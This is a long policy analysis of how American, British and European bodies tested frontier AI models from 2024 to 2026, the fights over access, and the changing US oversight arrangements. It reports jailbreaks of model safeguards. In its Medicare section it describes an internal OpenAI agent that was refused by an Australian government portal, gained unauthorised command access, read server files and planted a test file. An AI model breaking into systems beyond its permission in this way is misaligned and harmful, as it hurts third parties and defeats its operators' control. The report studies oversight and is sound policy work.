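| Sonnet, safeguards | Public jailbreaks mostly worked | Public and private jailbreaks routinely worked |
| o1, cyber | 45% of the same 40 challenges (35%) | 46% at "apprentice" level (46%) |
| o1, software | 48% on improving AI models (49%) | 50% on software engineering (67%) |
| Both, biology | Similar to comparison models, better with added tools | Not published |

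Both institutes got past Sonnet's safeguards. NIST doesn't report whether the British institute's private methods exposed anything that the public ones had not.

On the American cyber results alone, o1 looked clearly better than earlier models, and it solved three cryptography challenges that no other model had solved. The British institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them its own, and found that o1 did no better than the best comparison model at apprentice level. Together the results suggest a real but narrow improvement. The tests were small, though. By the technical report's formula, a score of 45% on 40 challenges has a standard error of about eight percentage points, and Sonnet's apparent shortfall in the American test was a single challenge.

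The published figures also disagree with each other. NIST's summary puts o1 at 36% on the British apprentice tasks, ten points behind the best comparison model, but the technical report puts both at 46%. The two summaries are hard to reconcile too. In November the American institute gave the upgraded Sonnet a score of 57% for improving AI models. In December NIST listed it among the comparison models for o1, yet the best of them scored only 49%. Either Sonnet's score had fallen by at least eight points in a month or the team had left it out of that test. A foreign regulator would need to know which before relying on the number.

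Both institutes worked under time pressure. NIST says only that access lasted for a "limited period". The version of o1 they received lacked some of the protections planned for release and had trouble using tools, so the testers had to adapt their software to it. According to the technical report, ordinary users with more time would probably find ways to get better performance from the model.

### The record since 2025

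No comparable side-by-side results exist for the leading models of 2025 and 2026. Second-hand accounts give a partial record:

- GPT-5 (2025). The UK institute tested it before release and found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, according to CEPA. OpenAI fixed them all before release.
- Claude Mythos and Fable (2026). Within a week of Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos back, the UK institute published a warning that the model could break into critical infrastructure that had been secure, CEPA reports. Anthropic's system card for Mythos and Fable lists several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none from the US institute, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The US institute also seems to have done some testing, days before the government's export controls took the models offline.
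- GPT-5.6 (2026). Transformer reports the same pattern in OpenAI's card, with several vulnerabilities from the UK institute and none from its American counterpart.

Neither account says how long the institutes had or what kind of access they received, and Transformer does not describe the vulnerabilities or how serious they were.

If Transformer's count is right, it weakens the case for sending all testing through the US institute. The British tests would have been the useful ones, and making American testing exclusive could have left those weaknesses in place. But the count doesn't show that the American scientists found nothing, because developers choose what to put in their system cards and some American findings may be classified. In June the administration also stopped the US institute from publishing its assessments. The British institute published no biology results for Sonnet or o1,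 so counting only published findings would give it zero there too.

The institutes may also have been testing for different things. A tester can measure what a model can do or how easily a user can get around its safeguards, and only the second kind of test normally produces a list of vulnerabilities. The published joint report on o1 covered only capabilities, so both institutes would score zero on Transformer's measure. By Transformer's figures, the British institute also has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, so the comparison may show the value of a well-funded tester more than the value of a second one.

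To separate the two, a study would have to assign similar models to one tester or to several, preferably at random, and compare what they found. No such study seems to exist. It would be easier for institutes to publish how far their findings overlap. Suppose the American institute found 8 weaknesses in a model, the British institute found 12, and 6 were the same. The British institute would have found 6 of the American institute's 8, or 75%. If it also found 75% of all the weaknesses, its 12 would imply a total of 16, of which the two institutes together found 14 and missed about 2. This estimate would be too low if both institutes tended to miss the same weaknesses, but it would still be better evidence than a list of credits in a system card. The institutes could publish these numbers without describing any of the weaknesses.

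### Whether private evaluators could do it

Groups outside government can also do the second test. CEPA mentions METR, a research institute in Berkeley that tests whether models could copy themselves and act on their own, and Apollo Research in London, which tests for deception. Both specialise in dangers that a general-purpose institute might cover less well. A developer could hire such a group without waiting for a treaty, and any competent outside team could have caught the kind of errors made in the 2024 pilot.

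Governments hold secret information about weapons and hostile hackers that private evaluators normally cannot see, which is why the American team brought in the National Security Agency. Private evaluators also depend more on the companies. Adan and colleagues count an evaluator as independent only if it can choose its methods, publish without undue influence and keep working over time. They cite earlier research that found people who rely on a company's computing resources come under pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access.

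The American and British institutes still face some of that pressure, because they too need developers' consent to get access. But developers don't pay the institutes' staff, and a company that shut out one of the institutes would have to explain itself to a government instead of just hiring another tester.

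## How developers have treated authorities outside their home country

In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting the UK institute test it or giving the institute an explanation, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. This seems to support the prediction that developers will give foreign authorities less than their own government. Many supporters of a single authority predict that companies facing many regimes will keep products out of some markets. Both have happened, but often for reasons other than those the predictions assume.

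### Britain's access since 2023

In May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, persuaded the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to let British officials test their models before release. He announced this in June as "early or priority access". According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), nobody had settled what the phrase meant. The government asked for the models' weights, which would have allowed deeper tests than questioning the models through a chat window. The companies refused. They had spent millions of dollars protecting the weights from theft, and sharing them with one government would have made it harder to refuse others, including undemocratic ones. Officials dropped the request and privately admitted it had been a mistake.

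The institute instead tested models on the companies' own servers. Some researchers worried that a company that could watch the tests might adjust its model to pass them, so the companies agreed not to log the tests or ask individual testers to identify themselves. In return, the testers agreed not to enter classified information. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that testers could ask about a harmless virus instead, because a model that gives detailed advice on that virus can do the same for a dangerous one. This substitution seems sound for testing general laboratory skill, but it could miss a danger that depends on a particular secret fact.

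By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, including at least three before launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The companies had kept their promise, but more narrowly than the government wanted and, at first, for only a few models.

Access before release then became routine. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June 2026, a minister said the institute was one of only a handful of organisations given both Claude Mythos and Anthropic's Fable before their release. About a week after Anthropic announced Mythos in April, the UK government used the institute's tests in an open letter warning business leaders about AI-assisted cyberattacks. It could not have published its findings so freely if it had only had a classified American assessment.

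Mythos 5.1, released to approved partners on 1 September, was the first Anthropic model that the UK AI Security Institute did not help test before release, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. An American official said the aim was to secure US systems before partners saw the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). Yet the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September. Either the US government had already finished testing Astra, or it had applied the policy less consistently than the official suggested.

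The US government dropped the request in October. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He added that a country that depends on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". On 1 December the institute published results for GPT-6.2 Astra. It had tested the model without the safeguards that normally stop it from helping with attacks, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), so in that respect its access is again better than a paying customer's.

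### The EU's five-month wait

The EU had more trouble getting access to Anthropic's Mythos. The Decoder reported that in April 2026 Germany's cybersecurity agency was in talks with Anthropic about the model but could not test it, and that the Commission did not say whether its AI Office had access. Schaefer reports in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (2026) that by 11 May the Commission had held four or five meetings with the company and still had no access. OpenAI, meanwhile, was sharing its specialised cyber model with the AI Office.

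In late May Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model. Months of argument followed over the type and scope of access, complicated by American restrictions on foreign users, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). In June CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from a Brussels think tank, already listed ENISA among the organisations that had received Mythos. But on 1 July the Commission said the offer had not yet led to effective access, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). Announcements of access are therefore weak evidence that anyone has begun testing.

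ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, three months after selected partners received it, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) adds that ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra.

| Model (2026) | UK institute | EU bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Tested in April | No access by mid-May |
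| OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, May | Not reported | Shared with the AI Office |
| Claude Mythos 5, June | Access before release | ENISA testing by 10 September |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | None at release | None at release |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Tested before release | ENISA testing by 11 September |
| Gemini 4 Argon, autumn | Testing by 12 October | Not reported |

Outside the United States, only the British institute had early access to Mythos in April. The other institutes, like the EU, had none at first.

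The EU's legal powers may have helped. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that a Commission spokesperson said in May that the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if it needed it, once those powers took effect in August. ENISA got its access within about six weeks of the powers taking effect. But Washington had also eased its restrictions by then, so the timing does not show which change mattered.

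A company that offers a model only to American organisations can argue that it has not placed the model on the European market. The Commission's right to demand access may therefore be weakest for restricted models, which are the ones foreign governments most want to examine early.

### Why the companies limited access

The companies have said little about their reasons. In its announcement of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said only that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, including foreign ones, as quickly as possible. Anthropic did not say whether it would have given the British institute the model if the US government had not objected.

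Security is the best-supported reason, since it was why the companies refused to hand over weights in 2023. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, suggested to Schaefer that Anthropic might want only the best outside testers, to limit both leaks and "bureaucratic drag". He said the UK institute had a proven record, while the AI Office was "an unknown quantity". His account is plausible, although he does not speak for Anthropic. If he is right, new authorities would be in an awkward position, because developers would expect a record that the authorities cannot build without access.

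Staff time is harder to assess. Law's remark about bureaucracy suggests that outside tests take up staff time, but the companies have not published how many hours a test takes. The long negotiation with ENISA must have used some of Anthropic's staff time. A standard access agreement, settled before the next model was ready, would save much of that time without reducing the number of testers.

A home government also has classified knowledge about weapons and about weaknesses in its own networks. Britain shares intelligence with the United States through the Five Eyes alliance. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the UK institute, told CEPA that this made the partnership "very robust". The EU is not a member, which may help explain why Britain got Mythos first. But classified knowledge is a reason to involve the American government, not a reason to stop a European agency from running unclassified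 tests as well.

The American government may have been the largest obstacle to EU access. TechRadar's *EU to talk with Anthropic over access to Mythos AI Model* reports that White House officials, citing security concerns, rejected Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to several dozen more organisations. Miami Herald's *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model* cites a person familiar with the talks, who said EU access would probably have needed American approval. If so, Anthropic's treatment of the EU is little evidence of what the company would have chosen.

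OpenAI gave the AI Office a cyber model in the same month and under the same government, which complicates this explanation. But the two models may not have been equally dangerous, and Anthropic may have had less freedom than OpenAI because it was in a dispute with the government over military uses of its models. The evidence supports a weaker version of the first prediction, that foreign authorities sometimes get less access and get it later, but how much less depends on the company, the foreign authority and the US government.

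The US government can cut off every foreign tester with a single decision, however many there are, which makes foreign institutes a less dependable safeguard. Its export restrictions in June shut out foreign users generally, and neither the British nor the Europeans got Mythos 5.1 in September. Sending all testing through the US institute would not remove this dependence, because foreign governments would then rely on the US government for the findings as well as for access.

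### Signing the EU Code

Developers have also differed over whether to sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models. About two dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, had signed it when the AI Act's duties for these models began in August 2025. Google signed but warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and objected to the copyright rules. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that the Code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act.

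Meta kept its European business, so it has to show compliance with the AI Act another way. xAI's partial signature suggests that at least one company found the safety rules acceptable but not the rest.

A signature is also a poor guide to early access. Anthropic signed the whole Code, and the EU still waited months for Mythos.

It is less clear whether developers use one safety framework for several laws, although the laws' wording would allow it. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. It may have done this to keep its more ambitious promises out of the document that California can enforce. A developer could still send the compliance document to New York, Illinois and Brussels. Outsiders cannot easily check whether the European version matches, because it need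 not be public.

### Products kept out of Europe

Companies have held AI products back from Europe several times. The best-known cases involved privacy or competition law.

| Product | What happened | Law at issue |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023, after an order from the data protection authority | Privacy |
| Google's Bard | Reached the EU in July 2023, almost four months after the US and Britain | Privacy |
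| Meta AI | Meta paused its European launch in June 2024 and began a limited one in March 2025 | Privacy |
| Apple Intelligence | Apple kept it off iPhones in the EU until spring 2025 | Competition (Digital Markets Act) |

In 2024, Meta also withheld the multimodal versions of its Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from European companies. It blamed unpredictable European regulation, and its main concern was whether privacy law allowed it to train on Europeans' data. The AI Act's duties for such models started a year later.

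These delays support the second prediction in a general way, since companies do hold products back when rules are uncertain or expensive to follow. But they are weak evidence about frontier-safety laws. A single American testing institute would not have prevented any of the delays, because privacy and competition authorities would have kept their powers. Two of the four products were assistants built into existing services, and the disputes were largely about what the companies could do with users' data and devices.

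Releases after the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply are a better test. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after that date, in Europe and the United States at the same time. This shows that the duties did not force the company to stay out of Europe, but one launch cannot show that the Act never causes delay, especially as the Commission could not yet enforce those duties. There is also no well-documented case of a developer keeping a frontier model out of California because of SB 53.

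In 2026, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards. Three days later, the US government, Anthropic's home government, ordered both models offline worldwide, citing a claimed way around the safeguards, according to CEPS. Foreign users lost access even though no foreign regulator had acted.

### The Medicare breach

Besides testing before release, a foreign authority needs a developer to tell it when a model has caused trouble in its territory. The best-documented case of such a warning concerns an OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian government website in 2026.

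On 18 June (early on 19 June in eastern Australia), an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. It turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, run by the government agency Services Australia. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. According to a later email from OpenAI, quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

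OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. He also said the agent's contact with three other Australian websites appeared entirely normal. But according to a timeline drawn from documents tabled in parliament in November, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one of those sites, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, before it moved on to Medicare.

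Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia noticed the intrusion at the time. After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI reviewed billions of past agent runs and found the intrusion. Its security team had recorded the Medicare incident by 12 August. On 10 September, at 2:42 a.m. Australian time, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public and offered to brief the agency.

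The email went unread for almost 36 hours. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* adds that staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September and that the agency told the Australian Signals Directorate's cybersecurity centre the same day. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's own AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email. Government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public on 23 September in New York, after complaining to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

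The prime minister's office therefore learned of the intrusion 92 days after it happened. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI had not recorded the incident. The company then knew about it for at least 29 days before the Australian government did, and the government took another nine days to inform the prime minister's office.

On the published facts, no frontier AI law seems to have required OpenAI to tell anyone about the incident. Australia had no such law, though its government plans to introduce one in 2027. California's law was in force, but the incident injured nobody, was far from catastrophic and did not, as far as is known, involve the model deceiving OpenAI. The New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect. The EU's rules probably did not apply either, since the harm was minor and outside Europe.

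Australia might have heard sooner if OpenAI had been required to report to a single home authority by a deadline. Only better monitoring by OpenAI or Services Australia could have shortened the first 54 days, but a deadline could have shortened the next 29. If a 15-day limit had run from 12 August, the American authority would have known by 27 August, two weeks before the email to Australia. With a 72-hour limit, it would have known 26 days before the email. Australia would have heard that early if the law covered an incident this small and the American authority passed the report on at once.

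There are reasons to doubt that it would have. The California and Illinois laws do not mention sending incident reports to foreign governments. The White House's request in September shows that the US government may want to secure its own systems before it shares a risk with allies. In October a new presidential task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). A report to the US government would help Australia only if an official there had a duty to forward it.

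A home authority would probably have had one advantage over OpenAI in knowing whom to call. The Australian and American institutes belong to the same international network, and the two countries' intelligence agencies work together closely. A call to the right office could have saved much of the nine days lost in Canberra. But Australia could get the same benefit by giving every frontier developer the number of an office that is staffed at night. If developers had a duty to notify the affected government directly, the message would not depend on Washington to pass it on.

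## The record of the US institute as the main point of contact

The US institute would be the obvious choice for a home authority that passes on warnings like the one about Medicare, because it already works with most of the leading American developers. Until spring 2026 it seemed to be becoming their main contact in government. Then it lost two directors in about three months and stopped publishing most of its findings, and the White House gave much of the work on frontier AI to other offices.

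### What the developers agreed to

The institute signed its first agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the agreements gave it access to each company's major new models before and after public release, and provided for joint research on how to measure and reduce risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart on feedback to the companies.

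*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes both agreements as memoranda of understanding with no legal force. A company could therefore stop cooperating without breaking the law. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include all the frontier developers.

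Still, the arrangement outlasted a change of administration. The Commerce Department had set up the institute after an executive order by President Biden. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025. The institute kept testing, and in May 2026 a spokesperson said its partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

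The terms changed because the institute's mandate had changed. U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) made it industry's main contact, told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and gave it several jobs besides testing American models:

- help industry to develop voluntary standards;
- assess foreign AI systems, including whether they contain backdoors;
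- track how American AI compares with that of other countries;
- represent American interests abroad against burdensome foreign regulation, and help ensure that the US dominates international AI standards.

The last job is hard to combine with testing. If the institute found an American model dangerous, a European regulator could cite the finding to restrict it, and the institute might then have to argue against the restriction. The institute's scientists can still report honestly, but their superiors have a reason to keep an awkward report private.

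In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements too. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers often supply versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can then measure what a model can do without first getting around its refusals. The agreements also support testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies may take part. By then the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

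Neither announcement names Meta. The institute can therefore claim agreements with five of the leading American developers, but not with all of them.

### What it can do that others cannot

The institute's biggest advantage is its connections inside government. The 2025 mandate required it to develop tests with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies. Someone at these agencies may be able to judge whether a model's advice about a weapon would work, which a private evaluator or a California official usually cannot do.

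The option of classified testing makes that knowledge easier to use. American officials can in principle ask a model the real question in a secure setting, whereas British testers have had to ask about harmless substitutes.

Transformer reports that the institute's technical staff are widely thought to be among the strongest in Washington. The institute's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, previously led work at OpenAI on aligning models with their developers' intentions.

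Until June 2026 the public benefited from some of this work. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote a letter praising the institute's public reports on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The reports described serious security vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's models, which American businesses could consider before using the models. Budd also argued that publishing findings helps other researchers build better tests.

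These strengths are a good reason to include the institute in every test of an American frontier model, but a weaker reason to exclude other testers, since the institute would keep its strengths even if British or European bodies also tested the model.

### The troubles of 2026

In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became the institute's director. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, left in July after about three months.

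It is unclear whether Fall chose to leave. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) says that he resigned. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, wrote to the Commerce Secretary that Fall had resigned, but later in the letter cited public reporting that the White House had ousted Fall. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has also been the institute's acting director since Fall left. The institute still had no permanent leader in November.

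In May the Commerce Department removed the part of its website that described the new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. According to Transformer, the department gave no explanation. In June the administration stopped the institute from publishing its assessments of models.

In July, despite the halt, the American and British institutes published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which found that its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks during the tests. The instruction may have covered only some kinds of report, or officials may have made an exception for joint work. Khanna complained that the institute had also stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although it was supposed to study the subject and publish evaluations as appropriate under the administration's own AI plan. In November the Associated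 Press still described the institute as having stopped publishing its research.

The institute has legitimate reasons to keep some findings secret. A report explaining how to make a model write working attack software would help attackers. But the institute could leave out the method and still publish which dangers it tested for, how the model compared with earlier ones and whether the developer had fixed the problems. Budd took a similar position. He supported the National Security Agency's growing role and asked the White House to let the institute publish "to the extent possible".

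Officials at the institute were also recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press. Critics told the AP that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought closer contact with the president could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money.

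This is the least certain of the institute's problems. The evidence comes from two unnamed sources, the White House did not answer specific questions about it, and the article gives no example of anyone changing a finding. It is also not unusual for a safety institute to be close to a head of government. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer of the British institute, also advises the prime minister on AI. But outsiders can read what the British institute publishes and judge for themselves, while the halt on publication makes political interference in Washington hard to detect or rule out.

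The new name, CAISSI, probably matters least, though a third name in three years is likely to confuse foreign officials about whom they are dealing with.

### Money, staff and output compared with Britain

The British institute has about eight times the funding of the US institute according to the Associated Press, and almost six times according to Transformer.

The two accounts disagree mainly about the American budget. The Associated Press counts only the $10 million that Congress allocates each year. Transformer adds half of a $10 million loan that the institute receives over two years from a federal fund for modernising technology, for a total of about $15 million in 2026. The first ratio implies a British budget of about $80 million, and the second just under $90 million. If the true figure were $85 million, the ratios would be 8.5 and 5.7, so both accounts could be right after rounding.

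The $15 million figure is the better guide to how much testing the institute could do in 2026, but $10 million is a better guide to how many permanent scientists it can hire, because the loan lasts only two years.

| | US institute | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | $10m from Congress; about $15m in 2026 with the loan | About $80m to $90m, implied by the two ratios |
| Staff | Less than a third of the British number | More than three times the American number |
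| Testing | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | More than 30 frontier models |
| Publication | Mostly stopped in June 2026 | Continuing in December 2026 |
| Power to compel developers | None | None |

On Transformer's figures, the British institute has less than twice as much money per employee as the American one, so most of the gap in their budgets comes from the number of staff. More staff would allow longer tests and more of them at once.

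The two bodies' testing figures are close despite their very different budgets, but the American figure counts evaluations while the British one counts models. One model could account for several American evaluations if the institute tested it before and after release. Neither figure measures how thorough the testing was, so a two-day check counts as much as a two-month study.

According to Transformer, the British institute also has more influence within its own government than the American one does. It contributes to regulation and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its interim director came from GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. Spending more on the American institute would not automatically give it the same standing, as the events of June 2026 showed.

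### Who suspended Claude Fable 5

On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer because of a government order that did not come from the US institute. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used national security export controls to bar foreign nationals from the models. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, calls this the first known use of export controls in this way and notes that a US official confirmed the directive.

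Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the directive arrived by letter at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards. The directive covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans, whom the directive did not cover.

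According to a 4 August letter from five Democratic senators, published in Office of Senator Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), the department and Anthropic then negotiated in private. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 for a set of trusted partners on 26 June, and the department lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. OpenAI also limited access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June, after talks with the administration.

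The US institute sits inside the Commerce Department, but according to Transformer its technical work had little influence on the order. Its scientists seem to have tested the model only days earlier, and Fall was reportedly briefed on the model's capabilities. Citing Politico, Transformer names seven officials who took part in the White House's early discussions of Mythos. None of them worked at the institute, although Fall later held technical meetings with Anthropic and the administration. The department later reopened access under pressure from the Treasury Secretary and the president's chief of staff.

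The decision depended on how much more an ordinary user could do with the bypass than without it, which the institute was well placed to assess. In 2024 both institutes had got past Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards, and the model stayed on sale. Fable was far more capable, so a bypass could have been much more dangerous, but it could also have been as narrow as Anthropic claimed. The government has not published any assessment that would show which was true.

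The senators asked, among other things, which agencies and officials decide whether to restrict a model, and what part the institute plays. One of them was Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate's intelligence committee, and if he had to ask, a developer or a foreign government could not be expected to know the answers.

### What grew up beside the institute

The suspension came ten days after an executive order gave leading roles to other agencies. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge of a secret process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. It also put them in charge of a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing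 them with other trusted partners.

Under the executive order, the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The order does not mention the US institute, though the leading agencies have to consult the Commerce Secretary, through the director of NIST. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's comparison of the final order with a draft from May, finds that the final version added the Commerce Secretary to the officials who must be consulted. The final version also cut the government's time with a model from up to 90 days to 30, after some in the industry had pushed for 14.

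The NSA may well be a better judge of cyberattack risks than the institute, but the order covers little else, while the institute also tests for biological and chemical dangers. The Congressional Research Service points out that developers can decline to take part and that 30 days may be too short to find some risks. It also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of many models would attract attackers. A single testing institute would have the same problem, since all the secrets would be in one place.

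The White House turned to audits after several companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan built on internal controls and independent audits. The auditors would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but had no announced testing agreement with the institute, while Microsoft has a testing agreement but did not sign the accord.

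A few days later the president announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who coordinate federal policy on AI. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* lists its four leaders: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The four, none of whom comes from the institute, report to the president and his chief of staff.

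The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. It then had 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. It agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on AI risk, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, will build and run a system through which developers warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. A home authority would have needed something close to this to warn Australia, but the institute will not run it. The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

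On 3 December members of the Force met the companies to set dates, which CNA reports from a White House statement:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It is also to announce how it will introduce controls that stop models from getting into systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls.
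- By the same day, each company "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards. At first they will have no settled requirements to check, though they could spend January learning how the company works.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain business if the government required accreditation. Her question is still a good one, because under a voluntary accord nobody could enforce rules on auditors' independence like those in Illinois, and the administration has not said how it will check that companies keep their promises.

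Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on civil rights and technology, asked the Associated Press what government testing is for if companies also hire outside evaluators. A reasonable answer is that an auditor can check whether a company follows its own procedures, while the institute can use secret knowledge to test the model itself. The institute's tests would complement the audits if someone used the results.

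By December 2026, a developer that wanted to deal with Washington had at least five places to go:

- the institute, for voluntary testing;
- the NSA, to learn whether a model is "covered";
- the Treasury and CISA, which work with the NSA on early access and on repairing software vulnerabilities;
- the export-control officials at Commerce, who can restrict a model;
- the Super Intelligence Force, for incident reports and the accord.

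The institute is still the official main contact for testing. But others make the decisions when there is a problem with a model, so a developer would be unwise to contact only the institute. Having one national authority was supposed to spare companies this confusion, which in this case was caused by the national government itself rather than by California or the EU.

### A single point of failure or an unfinished agency

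Opponents of a single authority can cite the events of 2026, when the administration removed a director, stopped most of the institute's reports and largely ignored its scientists in a major decision, all within about three months. If every foreign regulator had relied on those reports instead of running its own tests, they would all have lost that information in the same week of June.

But two people familiar with the institute's work told Transformer that it went on testing models and doing research as before. A company that wanted a confidential check on a new model may have found the institute as useful in July as in March. People outside the government, however, could no longer see the findings, and officials made decisions like the one about Fable with little regard for the tests.

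Other authorities limited the damage. The British institute continued to publish, and California still required transparency reports from developers, regardless of who ran the US institute. But this protection was incomplete. In September the White House kept some new models from British testers for several weeks, and no second tester could have prevented the order on Fable.

The new federal offices offer much less of this protection. The NSA, the Treasury and the Super Intelligence Force all answer to the same president as the institute, so a political decision to silence one of them could easily silence the rest. They may find different faults in a model, but their failures are correlated because they share this cause. A British institute or a state attorney general is less exposed to it.

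People who favour a central institute argue that the US institute's record in 2026 may reflect neglect more than centralisation, since Congress never wrote it into law and gives it $10 million a year. By August, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support, and the five senators want a statutory framework for evaluating models.

More money would help with the staff shortage but would have helped with little else. The administration removed Burns, stopped the reports and left the institute out of the Fable decision without consequence, and it could have done the same to an institute with $90 million.

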